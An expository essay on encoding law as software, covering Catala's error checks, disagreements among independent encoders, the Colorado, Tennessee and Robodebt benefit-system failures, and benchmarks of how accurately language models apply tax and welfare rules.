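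Their first full example was French family benefits, which are governed by 27 articles of the Social Security Code and various executive orders. The encoding came to about 1,500 lines, including the legal text. Its results matched those of the state's online simulator in every test the team could compare. The team then read the simulator's source code and found a mistake that the tests had missed. The simulator applied an income cap to families with one child in France's overseas territories, although the law exempts them. The simulator's maintainers corrected the mistake.

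Encoding housing benefit was a bigger job. Merigoux reported that the law filled 106 pages and the code about 7,000 lines. A lawyer and a programmer spent 50 hours working together, and legal research and other programming took another 120 hours. He put the work at one and a half to two months of one person's labor. The team found mistakes in the law as well as in software. An executive order gave an amount as €459 instead of €59.47 and omitted a table of figures. The government corrected both errors in July 2022.

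Two months is surprisingly little time for a major national benefit, but the US tax code would probably take much longer. Merigoux and colleagues spent four two-hour sessions with specialist lawyers on section 121 and encoded about 15 percent of it. At that pace, a whole section takes about 53 hours, and 1,900 sections would take one team roughly 50 working years. They thought a small team could finish the entire tax code in "a few years". Section 121 is reputed to be one of the hardest sections, so most of the others should go faster, but the estimate still looks optimistic. Language models may since have made drafting much faster, though somebody still has to compare each draft with the law.

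*Rules, Computation and Politics*, another study of French housing benefit, describes a different obstacle for people outside the government who want to check the official program. Its researchers had no access to the source code of Cristal, the system that calculates the benefit, so they had to build their own copy. They identified three kinds of small choice that developers made without anyone noticing: imprecision, simplification, and making parts of the rules invisible. They also found that the administration had no overview of this area of law as a whole, and that errors in the published texts were a normal part of its work. If so, whole-system oversight is missing even for a single benefit that takes up 106 pages.

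By 2026, rule engines were such ordinary public infrastructure that North Carolina delayed part of a change in food aid law until it could update its computer system. Encoding with methods as careful as Catala's was much less common. Goutagny, Fromherz and Monat (2024), in *CUTECat*, described the housing-benefit program as the largest real one available in Catala, at 19,655 lines including the legal text. *An Empirical Evaluation of a Coding Legislation Methodology* (2025) reports an estimate that a proficient coder encodes four or five pages of law a day, and that many coders burn out. The published work on Catala shows that the method finds mistakes, but it doesn't include an error rate for actual payments that could be compared with the 10.62 percent for SNAP.

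### What a computer can prove about an encoding

Once a law is in code, a computer can check it for certain kinds of mistake much more thoroughly than a reader can check a statute book. The easiest kind to understand is a contradiction, where two rules apply to the same case and give different results. Goutagny and colleagues illustrate this with an invented income tax. The normal rate is 20 percent, but households with incomes of $10,000 or less pay 10 percent, and households with three or more children pay 15 percent. A family with an income of $10,000 and three children fits both exceptions, so it might owe either $1,000 or $1,500.

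Catala uses the general rule if no exception applies, and the exception if exactly one does. If two or more apply and nobody has ranked them, it stops and reports a conflict, even if they would give the same answer. CUTECat, the checking tool that Goutagny and colleagues built, goes through the possible paths in a program and produces an example family for each one, so that a lawyer can see who falls into the conflict. The tool can't resolve the conflict, but a lawyer might decide that doubts should favor the taxpayer, and the programmer would then rank the 10 percent rate first.

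A gap is the opposite mistake, a case that no rule covers. If the heating statute paid $100 to households below $2,000 and $50 to households above $2,000, neither rule would apply to a household at exactly $2,000. Catala stops and reports an error here too.

A computer can also find rules that can never take effect. Suppose the legislature adds a fifth section to the heating statute, doubling the grant for care home residents whose rent includes heating. Nobody in that position gets a grant, since section 2 excludes them and section 4 removes the only way around that exclusion. The new section creates no contradiction, and a busy reader could easily miss the problem, but a program can establish that section 5 will never increase anyone's grant, which is almost certainly not what the legislature intended.

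These checks work on real law. CUTECat generated 186,390 test cases for French housing benefit in under seven hours of computing time. However, it handles dates and lists only partially, so full coverage is no longer guaranteed when they appear. This limitation is a problem for benefits law. Many of Britain's State Pension errors, for example, resulted from missed dates.

Errors can also arise in the software that turns encoded law into results. Merigoux and colleagues used a proof assistant, the same kind of software as Lean, to show that the core steps of Catala's translation into ordinary code are correct. CUTECat later found small differences in how the Python version rounded numbers, which the proof evidently hadn't prevented, and Goutagny and colleagues supplied a correction. Even small differences could matter in a benefits system, which rounds millions of amounts.

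But no such check can prove that the code matches the law. The version of the heating grant with "older than 75" has no contradictions, gaps or dead rules, so only someone who compares the code with the legal text will notice the mistake.

It isn't clear how well people can check whether such code matches the law. Merigoux and colleagues showed 18 French law students with no programming experience the Catala version of part of section 121, with one comparison deliberately reversed so that "at most" became "at least", or vice versa. After a short briefing and a question session, seven students said they could certify that the code did exactly what the law said, and two of those seven spotted the mistake. The researchers called this very encouraging for people with two hours' training in a foreign country's tax law. That's fair, but the other five were ready to vouch for code that contained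 the error. Experienced tax lawyers would presumably do better, but the study doesn't show by how much.

### Different people, different code

An experiment on speed limits, a very simple kind of law, suggests that competent people who encode the same statute separately can produce programs that behave differently, so an encoding does more than record what the statute says. Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog and two colleagues described the experiment in *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?*, which Hartzog and Greg Conti presented at a Stanford conference, according to Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013). The researchers recorded a car's speed over an hour-long commute and asked 52 programmers, working alone, to write software that would count the violations and issue mock tickets.

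The results ranged from no tickets to a ticket for every sensor reading above the limit. Both extremes are defensible readings of the law's wording. If a driver stays five miles an hour over the limit for a minute and the sensor takes a reading each second, the speed limit doesn't specify whether she has committed one offense or sixty, and a police officer might well have ignored it. Shay and her colleagues gave some of the programmers a specification that lawyers had reviewed, which reduced the differences but didn't remove them.

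In *Encoding legislation*, Witt, Huggins and colleagues (2023) had three research assistants with legal training encode parts of a harder statute, Australia's Copyright Act, in Turnip. Turnip is a language for defeasible logic, which, like default logic, lets exceptions defeat rules. In the first week the assistants separately encoded the exceptions for fair dealing, such as copying for research or news reporting. Before the second week they spent two hours agreeing on names for the key terms, then separately encoded other sections, on what copyright covers and what infringes it. The researchers measured how much of the wording each pair of encodings shared.

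The 2025 follow-up, *An Empirical Evaluation*, repeated the exercise with two teams of four students in Bangladesh. The students learned a fixed method for turning sentences into logical terms. They encoded the sections on coverage and infringement while the researchers monitored them, and encoded the fair dealing exceptions and one other section without help.

| Average similarity | Three coders, alone | Three coders, agreed terms | Two teams, unmonitored | Two teams, monitored |
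|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terms, as written | 4% | 58% | 47% | 89% |
| Terms, after adjustment | 40% | 85% | 58% | 98% |
| Rules, as written | 0% | 1% | 18% | 87% |
| Rules, after adjustment | 17% | 39% | 38% | 97% |

The adjustments differed slightly. Witt and colleagues edited matters of style, such as verb tenses and the form of names, while the researchers in the follow-up matched terms and rules that were worded differently but meant the same thing.

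The zero in the table looks worse than it is, because it partly reflects differences in how coders structured the same rules. One of the Australian coders represented "research or study" as a single condition, where another used eight. Programs with different structures can still decide every case identically. For example, "if A or B, then C" has the same effect as "if A, then C" and "if B, then C" written separately. Neither experiment ran a set of cases through the competing encodings to see how often the results differed, which a person claiming a benefit would want to know. Shay's experiment did compare results, and they differed greatly.

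Some of the improvement in the last column may come from easier text rather than training. In both experiments, the coders had more help with the sections on coverage and infringement than with fair dealing, and "fair" is an open-textured term. Both teams also heard from the same researchers during monitoring, so their agreement could partly reflect the researchers' interpretation, which might be wrong. A government would still be better off with one agreed interpretation than with several accidental ones, but it would need to make sure that the agreed one was lawful.

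### Three failures

A legal result can be wrong because the legal text contains an error, as with the €459 in the French order. The encoding can also depart from the text, the data can be wrong, or officials can be mistaken about what the law permits. People tend to blame "the algorithm" for all of these. Three public systems failed in different ways, and better encoding would have helped some much more than others.

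#### Colorado

Colorado began using a new computer system for Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes), food aid and other benefits in 2004. In *Technological Due Process* (2008), an early and influential article on automated government decisions, law professor Danielle Citron reported that programmers had put more than 900 incorrect rules into the system, which led to hundreds of thousands of wrong decisions. One of these rules denied Medicaid to patients with breast or cervical cancer based on income and asset limits that were in neither federal nor state law.

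In that case the programmers had encoded a sound text incorrectly. Citron's main objection was that they had in effect changed the law. An agency normally has to publish a proposal for a new income limit and let people comment, but nobody outside the project could see this limit until someone had lost her treatment because of it. The checks described above might also have missed it, because an invented income limit can be consistent with all the other rules in a program. A lawyer who compared the rule with the statute would probably have spotted the error at once.

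#### Tennessee

Tennessee's Medicaid program, TennCare, switched to the Tennessee Eligibility Determination System (TEDS), built by the consulting firm Deloitte, in 2019. TEDS can approve an application overnight with no human involvement. In 2024, the US District Court for the Middle District of Tennessee ruled in the class action *A.M.C. v. Smith* that "programming errors and design defects" had kept TEDS from consistently considering every category under which people might qualify.

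The categories that caused the most trouble show how rules interact. People who receive Supplemental Security Income (SSI), a federal payment to elderly and disabled people with little money, get Medicaid automatically. Some people who lose SSI can keep Medicaid through other categories, each of which ignores a different part of their income. One, for people disabled before age 22, ignores the Social Security benefits they receive on a parent's record. Another, known as Pickle, ignores only the cost-of-living increases since the person lost SSI.

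For several months TEDS didn't consistently load the markers that showed who might belong in these categories. Workers could have looked the markers up elsewhere but didn't always do so. A program that assumes by default that no exception applies will treat a person whose marker failed to load the same as a person who has no marker.

Other people lost coverage because of bad data. When TennCare moved its records into TEDS, it put one disabled man in the Pickle category instead of the category for people disabled in childhood. As a result, TEDS counted too much of his income, found him over the limit and began to end his coverage. Although he was over the limit for Pickle, a system that worked properly would have gone on to check the other category, so his case involved a faulty encoding as well as a faulty record.

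In another case TennCare merged a mother and her children with an unrelated family, because both families had the same case number in the old system. Its letters went to the wrong address, and TEDS cancelled coverage for her and her five children when she didn't reply. She found out by phoning three days later, and couldn't have an operation that TennCare had already approved. The agency had no way to identify the other people it had put in the wrong household, and waited for them to appeal or reapply.

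In Tennessee, both the encoding and the data were wrong. The court also found that TennCare had unlawfully denied hearings to people who couldn't show what it considered a valid factual dispute, which would have been an error of law even in a paper-based system. The National Health Law Program's *Case Explainer* (2024), published by an organization that helped bring the lawsuit, quotes the judge as writing that TennCare "sat on its hands for months" before correcting errors across the system.

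Supporters of automation could say, with some justification, that Tennessee's earlier systems were antiquated and that TEDS was much more capable. The case suggests that complexity matters, because the categories most likely to go wrong were obscure, overlapping and decades old, and a simpler program would have had fewer of them to overlook. But it doesn't suggest that the rules were beyond anyone's understanding, since the court explained them in about a page.

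#### Robodebt

The Australian government's Robodebt scheme, which ran from the mid-2010s until 2019, harmed people through a calculation that required only simple arithmetic. Even so, it is often cited as a warning about complex automated decisions. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026), for example, uses it as a documented case of automated decisions harming people on a large scale without adequate legal control.

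Australian benefits depended on what a person earned in each fortnight. Robodebt divided a person's annual income from tax records by 26 and assumed the person had earned that average every fortnight. Suppose a woman earned $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half, when she earned nothing. Suppose also that the benefit was $500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for each dollar of income above $200. She was entitled to $500 in each of her 13 fortnights out of work, and received it. Averaging makes it look as if she earned $1,000 a fortnight all year, which would have reduced her benefit to $100 a fortnight. The system would then demand $5,200 that she didn't owe.

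The scheme rested on a false legal premise, that an average of annual income could stand in for evidence of what someone had earned in a given fortnight. The text of the law and the annual figures from the tax office were right, and the program did what its designers wanted. The government conceded in a 2019 court case that it couldn't lawfully raise a debt that way. Witt and colleagues report that the scheme produced hundreds of thousands of wrong debts and a class action settlement worth more than A$1.8 billion, and that the judge called the scheme a "massive failure in public administration".

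A Royal Commission reported in 2023 that in 2014, before the scheme began, government lawyers had advised against income averaging. Witt and colleagues therefore seem too generous in describing the legal errors as encoded inadvertently. Whatever the officials believed, they replaced a rule that required a lot of information with one that required very little, and left it to the people affected to prove the result wrong.

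Robodebt therefore failed because of an unlawful simplification, and complexity had little to do with it. A reviewer could have understood the whole calculation, and CUTECat would not have flagged the division by 26 as an error. The case is rather good evidence that a system can be unlawful even when people understand it completely, but it does little to show that law is too complex to automate.

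### What happens to interpretation

Some critics object to coded law even when the encoding is accurate. Frank Pasquale, a law professor, argued in *A Rule of Persons, Not Machines* (2019) that the flexibility of legal language is part of what makes law accountable. He accepted that automation can work where both the law and the facts are clear. But he thought that due process and appeals depend on people giving reasons to other people in ordinary language, and that software can't replace this. On his view, a lawyer who argues that "necessary" childcare should include an hour's travel is using the law as it was meant to work, not exploiting a defect in the drafting.

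COHUBICOL, a European research project on computational law led by the legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt, is also concerned that programmers have to interpret a statute before any dispute arises. A court normally interprets it afterwards, when it has heard both sides and knows who will win or lose. The programmer has to choose one interpretation for everyone, with nobody there to argue the other side. The system then applies her interpretation until somebody with enough time and money challenges it.

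The usual reply is that programmers can leave open-textured terms to people. The program can prompt a caseworker to say whether the childcare was necessary, record her answer and do the arithmetic, all without a coded definition of "necessary". Witt and colleagues marked each term that needed human interpretation with an asterisk. A rule engine used this way could handle the tedious part of the refugee family's SNAP claim and leave the judgement about childcare to someone who can talk to the mother.

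This reply works well for words that everyone recognizes as vague, but less well for words that look precise. Section 121 requires a seller to have lived in the home for two years, which the Catala version represents as 730 days. Two years that include a leap day last 731 days, so somebody had to choose between the two numbers. Treasury regulations happen to allow 730 days, but that rule is not in section 121 itself. Similarly, "care home" in the heating statute looks precise, but it is unclear whether the term covers a sheltered flat with a nurse on call.

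Witt and colleagues found many interpretive difficulties in the Copyright Act, including ambiguous grammar, lists that might not be complete, and terms whose meaning depended on other provisions. Lawyers could settle many of these by consulting definitions and case law, but others depended on facts nobody could know in advance. Australian courts also sometimes depart from the grammatical meaning of a provision because of its context or purpose, so even a clear sentence may need interpretation.

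The team can therefore leave an open term to people only if somebody has noticed that it is open. If the team put an asterisk beside every word that might conceivably cause a dispute, caseworkers would face hundreds of questions per claim and the engine would save them very little time, so in practice it has to guess which terms will matter. It could reduce the harm from a wrong guess by letting caseworkers reopen any condition, with or without an asterisk, when the facts of a claim don't fit it. TEDS could reach a decision with no caseworker involved, so in many cases there was nobody to reopen a condition.

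## How accurately language models apply interlocking rules

A language model can read a regulation without anyone encoding it first, which would save the weeks of work it took to encode French housing benefit. An agency could give the model the refugee family's file and ask how much food aid they should get. The model would then have to find the rules, interpret them and do the arithmetic, and it could make a mistake at any point. Alternatively, the agency could have the model translate the regulations, or the family's papers, into code and let a rule engine do the calculation. The model's mistakes would then be in the code and facts that the engine receives.

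### Partial credit and fully correct answers

*Tax Agent Bench* (2026), by the AI evaluation company Vals AI, tests models on the kind of questions a company's tax department has to research. Tax professionals wrote the 193 questions. Each model had up to three hours per question and tools to search the web, look up statutes, read documents and calculate. Another model graded the answers against the experts' checklists, which averaged about 24 checks.

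Each check is worth one to three points. About 40 percent of the checks are compulsory, and an answer that fails any of those gets zero for the whole question. Otherwise the score depends on the points earned and on whether the cited sources exist:

> score = share of points × (0.7 + 0.3 × share of citations that are real)

An answer that earns 20 of 25 points, with half its citations real, scores 0.8 × 0.85, or 68 percent.

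In September 2026 the best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, averaged 77.64 percent but passed every check on only 49.22 percent of the questions. The average combines complete answers with partial ones and zeros, so a client can't tell from it which kind she has. She needs to know, because a company that files the right form with the right figures a month late may still owe a penalty.

The stricter figure has its own problem, because it counts an omission as a failure. One published sample question was about a tax credit that New York and California give to partners in a business, and whether the state refunds any unused credit. Twelve of the 18 models scored zero, and 11 of those failed the same compulsory check, on how New York treats a partner who receives credits from more than one business. The question didn't mention such partners. A careful adviser might well have covered them,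 but a model that left them out hasn't necessarily misstated the law. The share of answers that would mislead a client is therefore probably lower than the 51 percent that failed a check, though the scores don't separate wrong answers from incomplete ones.

Newer models haven't consistently done better. In results up to late November, Vals AI's *Independent Evaluation, Unbiased Benchmarks* gives Google's Gemini 4 Neon 54.89 percent on the tax questions, Claude Fable 5.1 50.75 percent and the newer Claude Fable 5.2 only 32.09 percent. Fable 5.1's score is close to its earlier 49.22 percent, so these are probably shares of fully correct answers and not comparable with the 77.64 percent. Despite its low tax score, Fable 5.2 topped Vals AI's general index when it came out. Vals AI's announcement for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra covered science, coding and finance but gave no tax score.

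The gap between partial and full credit is even wider in immigration law. Fable 5.1 averaged 75.4 percent on 262 questions that Vals AI put to models through conversations with simulated clients, but only 26.3 percent of its answers were fully correct. Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench* (2026) covers questions from people who receive or want food aid under SNAP. Claude Opus 5 had the best score in October 2026, at 76.93 percent. That score is also a pass rate on experts' criteria, so an agency can't use it to work out how many people would get an entirely correct answer.

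Tax returns are a better test of whether models can carry a calculation through to the end. For *TaxLab*, Columbia University's DAPLab wrote 3,142 rules for US individual income tax, and an accountant checked each one against its official source. The group then ran the rules to produce correct returns for 55 invented taxpayers. Models had to complete the same returns but started with some facts missing. They could get these from a simulated taxpayer, who answered only the specific question asked.

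Fable 5.1 scored highest on key fields, with 91.9 percent correct, and on final outcomes, with 81.8 percent correct. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest share of returns with every key field right, at 64.0 percent. Therefore, at least one in six of Fable 5.1's returns had the right final outcome but a wrong figure in a key field. Someone who checked only the final outcome would have passed those returns.

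### Two hundred steps

A long calculation can fail even if nearly every step is reliable. Suppose a benefit takes 200 steps to calculate, a model gets each step right 99.9 percent of the time, and errors at different steps are independent. The chance of getting all 200 steps right is 0.999^200, or about 82 percent, so about 18 families in 100 would have at least one error. At 99 percent per step, only about 13 families in 100 would get a fully correct calculation. To get 99 families in 100 right, the model would need to be about 99.995 percent reliable at each step.

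Real errors aren't independent, though. If a model gets the father's immigration status wrong, it will also get the family's countable earnings, rent and net income wrong, even if it does the later arithmetic perfectly.

*TaxCalcBench* (Bock, Molisee and colleagues, 2025), an older test, gave models 51 fairly simple federal tax returns to complete, with every necessary fact supplied. The researchers work for Column Tax, which makes tax calculation software. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got 81 percent of the lines right but only 32 percent of whole returns. If its errors had been independent, it would have gotten a return with ten scored lines fully correct about 12 percent of the time, and longer returns less often. It did better because its errors clustered, with one mistake causing others in the same return.

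Some of those mistakes were tiny. For example, Claude Opus 4 calculated a tax bill of $2,789 from the percentage rates, but the official instructions require a lookup table, which gives $2,792. Counting lines within $5 as correct raised Gemini's share of correct returns to 52 percent.

When wrong steps bunch together in the same cases, more cases are entirely correct. In the example with 200 steps, the average family has 0.2 wrong steps. If wrong steps always came in groups of ten, only 2 percent of families would have any, instead of 18 percent. But the errors may affect the same kinds of people every time. Columbia DAPLab reported that Claude Opus 5.5's error rate on the medical and dental deduction was 5.2 times its average. A taxpayer with large medical bills is therefore much more likely to get a wrong result than the overall score suggests.

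Different models can also make the same mistake, as eleven did on the New York tax credit, so agreement between models is weaker evidence of a correct answer than it looks. Officials' errors cluster too, as the State Pension underpayments did.

### Exceptions to exceptions

Lasky's accounting students did worst on cross-references that expressed exceptions, and some language models have had similar trouble. For *Confidently Wrong* (2026), Simpson, Kozak and Doake wrote 225 test scenarios with long and short exception chains. They work for Aethis, which sells the rule engine they compared the models with, so they had a commercial interest in the models' failures.

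About 100 of the scenarios covered two real requirements for British citizenship, on knowledge of life in the UK and on English. The leading models they tested got all of these right. The other scenarios used an invented law on spacecraft crews and an invented insurance policy, both with deeper exceptions. Under the spacecraft law:

1. A pilot needs a license and at least 500 flying hours.
2. Pilots aged 60 or over are exempt from that requirement.
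3. The age exemption doesn't apply to orbital missions.
4. Anyone with at least 1,000 flying hours is exempt, whatever their age or mission.

A 59-year-old pilot with 1,000 hours and no license qualifies under the fourth rule. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected this pilot on all three attempts, apparently because they treated the experience exemption as if it also depended on age. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 answered correctly every time.

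Simpson and colleagues describe two kinds of error. In "exemption anchoring", the applicant fails the main requirement and the model gives too little weight to the other ways of qualifying. In "exception chain collapse", the model fails to track which exception overrides which. In the March tests, every error on these scenarios was a wrongful refusal. This is worrying for a benefits agency because exemptions exist mainly for people who can't meet the normal requirement.

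Opus 4.6 failed 7 of the 68 spacecraft scenarios. When the researchers ran each of the seven another ten times, it got all 70 attempts wrong. They then told the model to evaluate each exemption separately. Wrongful refusals fell from seven to four, but the model also approved 20 applicants who didn't qualify, up from none, and its accuracy dropped from 90 percent to 65 percent. This was only one alternative prompt, and a better one might have worked.

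The Aethis engine scored 100 percent on the 225 scenarios, but this is weak evidence that it applies the law correctly, because the answer key came from the same encoded rules that the engine ran. The score shows only that the engine executes its rules consistently. If the encoding had misstated a statute, the engine would still have scored 100 percent. A member of the team who isn't a lawyer wrote the insurance scenarios, and no insurance professional reviewed them.

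### Models that change without notice

In April 2026, Simpson and colleagues repeated some of the tests using the same prompts and model names. Most of the errors they had reported did not recur.

| Model and test | March 2026 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, spacecraft | 89.7% | 98.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, spacecraft | 91.2% | 88.2% |
| GPT-5.4, insurance | 96.6% | 100% |

The April insurance test added 16 scenarios, but GPT-5.4 also got right the ones it had failed in March. Neither company had announced a new version. Sonnet's drop was two more failures out of 68, which could easily be chance. Chance is a poor explanation for Opus's improvement, because it now mostly got right scenarios that it had previously failed 70 times out of 70.

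A faulty test can make a model seem to have changed. The researchers had earlier reported that GPT-5.4 got only 7 of 11 insurance scenarios right when set to reason less. When they repeated the test with better records, it got all 11 right, and they withdrew the finding because an error in their test software had probably caused it. They couldn't repeat their test of GPT-5.3 because OpenAI had withdrawn that model.

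The changes were mostly improvements, and a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7, got all 68 spacecraft scenarios right. Long chains of exceptions are therefore not a fixed limit on what language models can do. The models also got 18 to 20 of 20 harder insurance scenarios right. Three of the four model set-ups got the same scenario wrong. They said the policy covered a builder on a £200 million project for damage done in reaching a defective part. The policy restores cover for such damage on large projects, but this claim had already failed an earlier condition.

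Even an improvement to a model can be a problem for an agency if nobody knows about it. Suppose a state tests a model in March, approves it for SNAP cases and publishes its accuracy. By April the model may behave differently under the same name, and two families with identical facts could get different results. The agency could avoid this by running a fixed copy of a model with downloadable weights on its own computers, but it would then have to decide when to accept improvements and find a way to keep the copy up to date with the law.

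### Translating law into code

A rule engine doesn't change in this way, so several research groups have tried to combine one with a language model. *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2026) compared the two uses of a model on 100 invented tax cases. The task in each case was to calculate the tax someone owed under nine sections of the US tax code. Earlier researchers had edited these sections to remove ambiguities.

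In the direct method, the model read the statutes and the facts and calculated the tax. In the second method, it translated both into Prolog, the language Sergot's team used for the British Nationality Act. An engine then ran the program. In the third, people had already encoded the statutes, so the model translated only the facts, with five similar cases as examples. An answer counted as right only if it matched the correct tax to the nearest dollar. If the program failed to run or took more than ten seconds, the system gave no answer.

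| Model and method | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, direct | 76 | 24 | 0 |
| GPT-5, translates law and facts | 53 | 13 | 34 |
| o3, translates law and facts | 75 | 15 | 10 |
| GPT-4.1, direct | 48 | 52 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1, translates facts only | 87 | 8 | 5 |
| GPT-4.1, facts only, two attempts must agree | 81 | 5 | 14 |
| GPT-4.1, facts only, must match its direct answer | 47 | 0 | 53 |

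Translating everything reduced GPT-5's wrong answers mostly because the system more often gave no answer. That can still be an improvement, because an official can take over a case the system declines but can't tell a wrong figure from a right one just by looking at it. In the most extreme case, shown in the last row, the system made no mistakes but declined more than half of the cases.

Jurayj and colleagues also estimated what errors would cost. They counted any overpaid tax in full, a 20 percent penalty on large underpayments, and $270, the average American's cost of filing, for each unanswered case. Requiring GPT-4.1 to reach the same answer in two attempts cut the estimated cost from about $248 a return to about $40, although the $248 figure is very uncertain because a few large errors can account for most of it.

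GPT-4.1 gained the most from rules that people had encoded. Those rules were correct by design, so the eight wrong answers must have come from the model's translation of the facts. For example, if the model records the wrong number of dependents, it can get a family's result wrong even when the rules are encoded perfectly.

#### Testing for memorized answers

The tax cases have been public since 2020, so models may have seen the answers in training. Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoners or Translators*, tested for this with a multiple-choice quiz in which models had to pick the original wording of a case from close paraphrases. After correcting for guessing and for models' preference for certain answer positions, they estimated Gemini 3 Pro's familiarity with the cases at 90 percent or more, and GPT-4o's at 25 to 29 percent.

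When the numbers in the cases and statutes were changed, GPT-5's accuracy in answering directly fell from 98 to 73 percent on yes-or-no questions that required calculation. Its accuracy stayed at 95 percent when it instead translated the facts for an engine with human-coded rules.

Memorization probably explains only part of the fall. The researchers made the false statements in the new questions by changing the correct tax by 1 to 5 percent, so those statements may have been harder to reject. When GPT-5 had to calculate the exact tax instead, its direct score fell only from 80 to 74 percent. The engine also had an advantage, because the researchers ran the human-coded rules to get the correct answers to the changed questions.

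Translating cases for the engine was less accurate than answering directly when a case needed no arithmetic, such as one about whether someone was a dependent. GPT-5 got 90 percent of those cases right when it answered directly and 81 percent when it used the engine. Translation into the engine's fixed vocabulary may lose something the model would have understood from the text.

An outside test of the Aethis engine also suggests that translation leaves a fair number of errors. Simpson and colleagues had a language model extract the facts for the engine in 949 cases from LegalBench, a public set of legal tasks. The combined system got 94.8 percent right, compared with about 92.6 percent for Claude Opus 4.7 alone. The difference is statistically significant, but the combined system still scored well below the 100 percent that the engine achieved when it received the facts in perfect form.

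#### When a model writes the rules

Coding rules by hand is expensive, so Kim, Kwack and colleagues (2026), in *Code-as-Auditor*, had GPT-5 encode whole regulations. A verifier scored each draft and returned comments for the next one, usually for up to ten rounds. A much smaller model then answered questions about the facts of a case, and the code determined which articles the organization had broken.

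In one Korean case, an agency outsourced the processing of 170 million facial images in June 2020 but did not disclose this until October 2021. A language model that judged the case directly concluded that the agency had complied because it had disclosed the outsourcing. The generated code had a separate condition for timing, so it identified the late disclosure as a violation.

The researchers measured their system with the F1 score, which is high only if a system finds most of the violations and raises few false alarms. It scored 90.7 out of 100 on the EU's AI Act, 61.2 on the GDPR (the EU's data protection law) and 55.3 on 406 real decisions under Korea's privacy law. On the Korean cases it found 80 percent of the violations, which implies that only about 42 percent of the violations it reported were real. Its F1 score there was still much better than the 29.4 the small model scored when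 asked directly.

More self-checking eventually lowered performance. The score on the Korean cases was 16.3 points lower after 14 rounds of revision than after ten. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their checks can establish that the code is well formed, but not that it preserves the statute's meaning. When the system has no evidence on a point, it can't distinguish between a record that contains none and a relevant sentence that the model missed. Tennessee's TEDS had a similar weakness with markers that failed to load.

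Benefits law has had less testing of this kind. The Beeck Center's *The Digital Benefits Network and Massive Data Institute Experiment with AI* (2025) describes four experiments at Georgetown University with SNAP and Medicaid rules from seven US states. The researchers asked chatbots about eligibility and had models summarize official policy documents, fill in a template of rules for each state, and write eligibility software. The models did better with detailed prompts and simple policies. They needed outside knowledge and repeated human correction when the logic was complex.

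Those models date from 2024, and newer ones would very likely write better code. Someone would still have to confirm that the code matched the law, and the law students who checked Catala code found this hard.

### Rules, authorities and missing facts

The number of rules does not seem to be the main difficulty for language models, since they do not do worst on the longest laws or on long calculations. The argument for automation assumes that officials struggle because there are too many rules for one person to hold in mind. In the tax questions from Vals AI, numbers and calculations were the easiest category for nearly every model, with a best score of 87.97 percent. The best score was 73.18 percent on forms and filings, and 71.08 percent on disputes and precedents, where a model has to decide which rules and rulings apply.

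The privacy tests support the same conclusion. Korea's law has only 76 articles, compared with 113 in the EU's AI Act, but it has almost twice as many cross-references per article, and it was the hardest of the three regulations for the system that Kim and colleagues built. The test cases came from different sources, so the cross-references may not fully explain the difficulty. SNAP experts who reviewed models' answers for Vals AI also saw accuracy drop when a question combined several interacting rules, such as those on household composition, income deductions and state thresholds. So interactions between rules make the law harder for models to apply, while length alone seems to matter much less.

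Finding the right authority is a more serious problem. On tax questions that only required identifying the governing rule and its source, models scored from 44.23 to 81.29 percent, even though they all had the same tools for looking up the law.

Recent changes in the law are especially hard for models to find. Vals AI reported that, on immigration questions, models met 64.0 percent of the experts' criteria on established law and 7.3 percent of those on rules from 2025 and 2026. With web search, the best model met 43.1 percent of the criteria on recent rules. The refugee family's claim depends on such a change. A model that applied the 2024 SNAP rules without error would still get the benefit wrong, because it would treat the father as eligible.

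Missing facts seem to matter even more for benefits. A June 2026 Vals AI analysis of 459 SNAP scenarios compared models with and without web search, and with and without the chance to ask follow-up questions.

| Average pass rate | No web search | Web search |
|---|---|---|
| One answer, no follow-up questions | 28.2% | 32.7% |
| Follow-up questions allowed | 52.7% | 58.4% |

Being able to ask questions added 24.5 points, and web search alone added 4.5. Some of the gain from questions may come from the format, since a longer conversation gives a model more chances to mention the points on a checklist. But the result also fits the experience of interviewing claimants. The mother in the refugee family may not think to mention what she earns from minding a neighbor's child, and a model can't find that out by knowing more law.

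Models also did badly on matters that each office handles differently, such as how to rebook a missed interview or replace a lost benefits card, because agencies often don't publish those procedures. But median scores were almost the same in states where counties or regions run the program (57.9 percent) as in states that run it centrally (59.9 percent). Vals AI suggests that this is because the locally run group includes large states such as California and New York, which people write about more.

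The main difficulty depends on the kind of law. In corporate tax, where the question usually includes the facts, models mostly struggle to find the right authorities and work out which ones apply. In welfare, they lack the claimant's facts and the local office's procedures. Even a model with every SNAP rule in memory would need someone to ask a mother about her childcare, and someone at the county office to explain what happens when she misses an interview.

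## When a decision can be computed but not explained

Software can calculate a family's benefit correctly and still leave them with no idea why they got that amount. A decision is opaque when someone affected by it, or supervising it, cannot find out or understand how the decision-maker reached it. Opacity does the most harm when the result is wrong, because a claimant can't tell what to dispute if she doesn't know why an agency refused her.

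### Kinds of opacity

Chesterman (2020), in *Through a Glass, Darkly*, sorts opaque systems by what makes them hard to understand. Proprietary systems are opaque because their owners keep the workings secret. Only specialists can follow complex systems. Naturally opaque systems learned from data and contain no series of steps that a person could read. He thinks courts already know how to deal with the first two kinds, since they can order a company to disclose its method and call experts to interpret it. Naturally opaque systems may need new forms of explanation. Without them, people must either accept unexplained decisions or keep some decisions away from machines.

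Idaho's home care program had more than one of these problems. Around 2011 the state began using a new tool to set disabled people's care budgets, and some fell by as much as 42 percent. The state called the tool's formula a trade secret and refused to reveal it, according to The Markup (2020). Officials who heard appeals said questioning the result was beyond their authority and expertise, so disclosure alone wouldn't have helped much. A lawsuit later revealed that the state had thrown away most of its data as flawed and built the formula from what was left.

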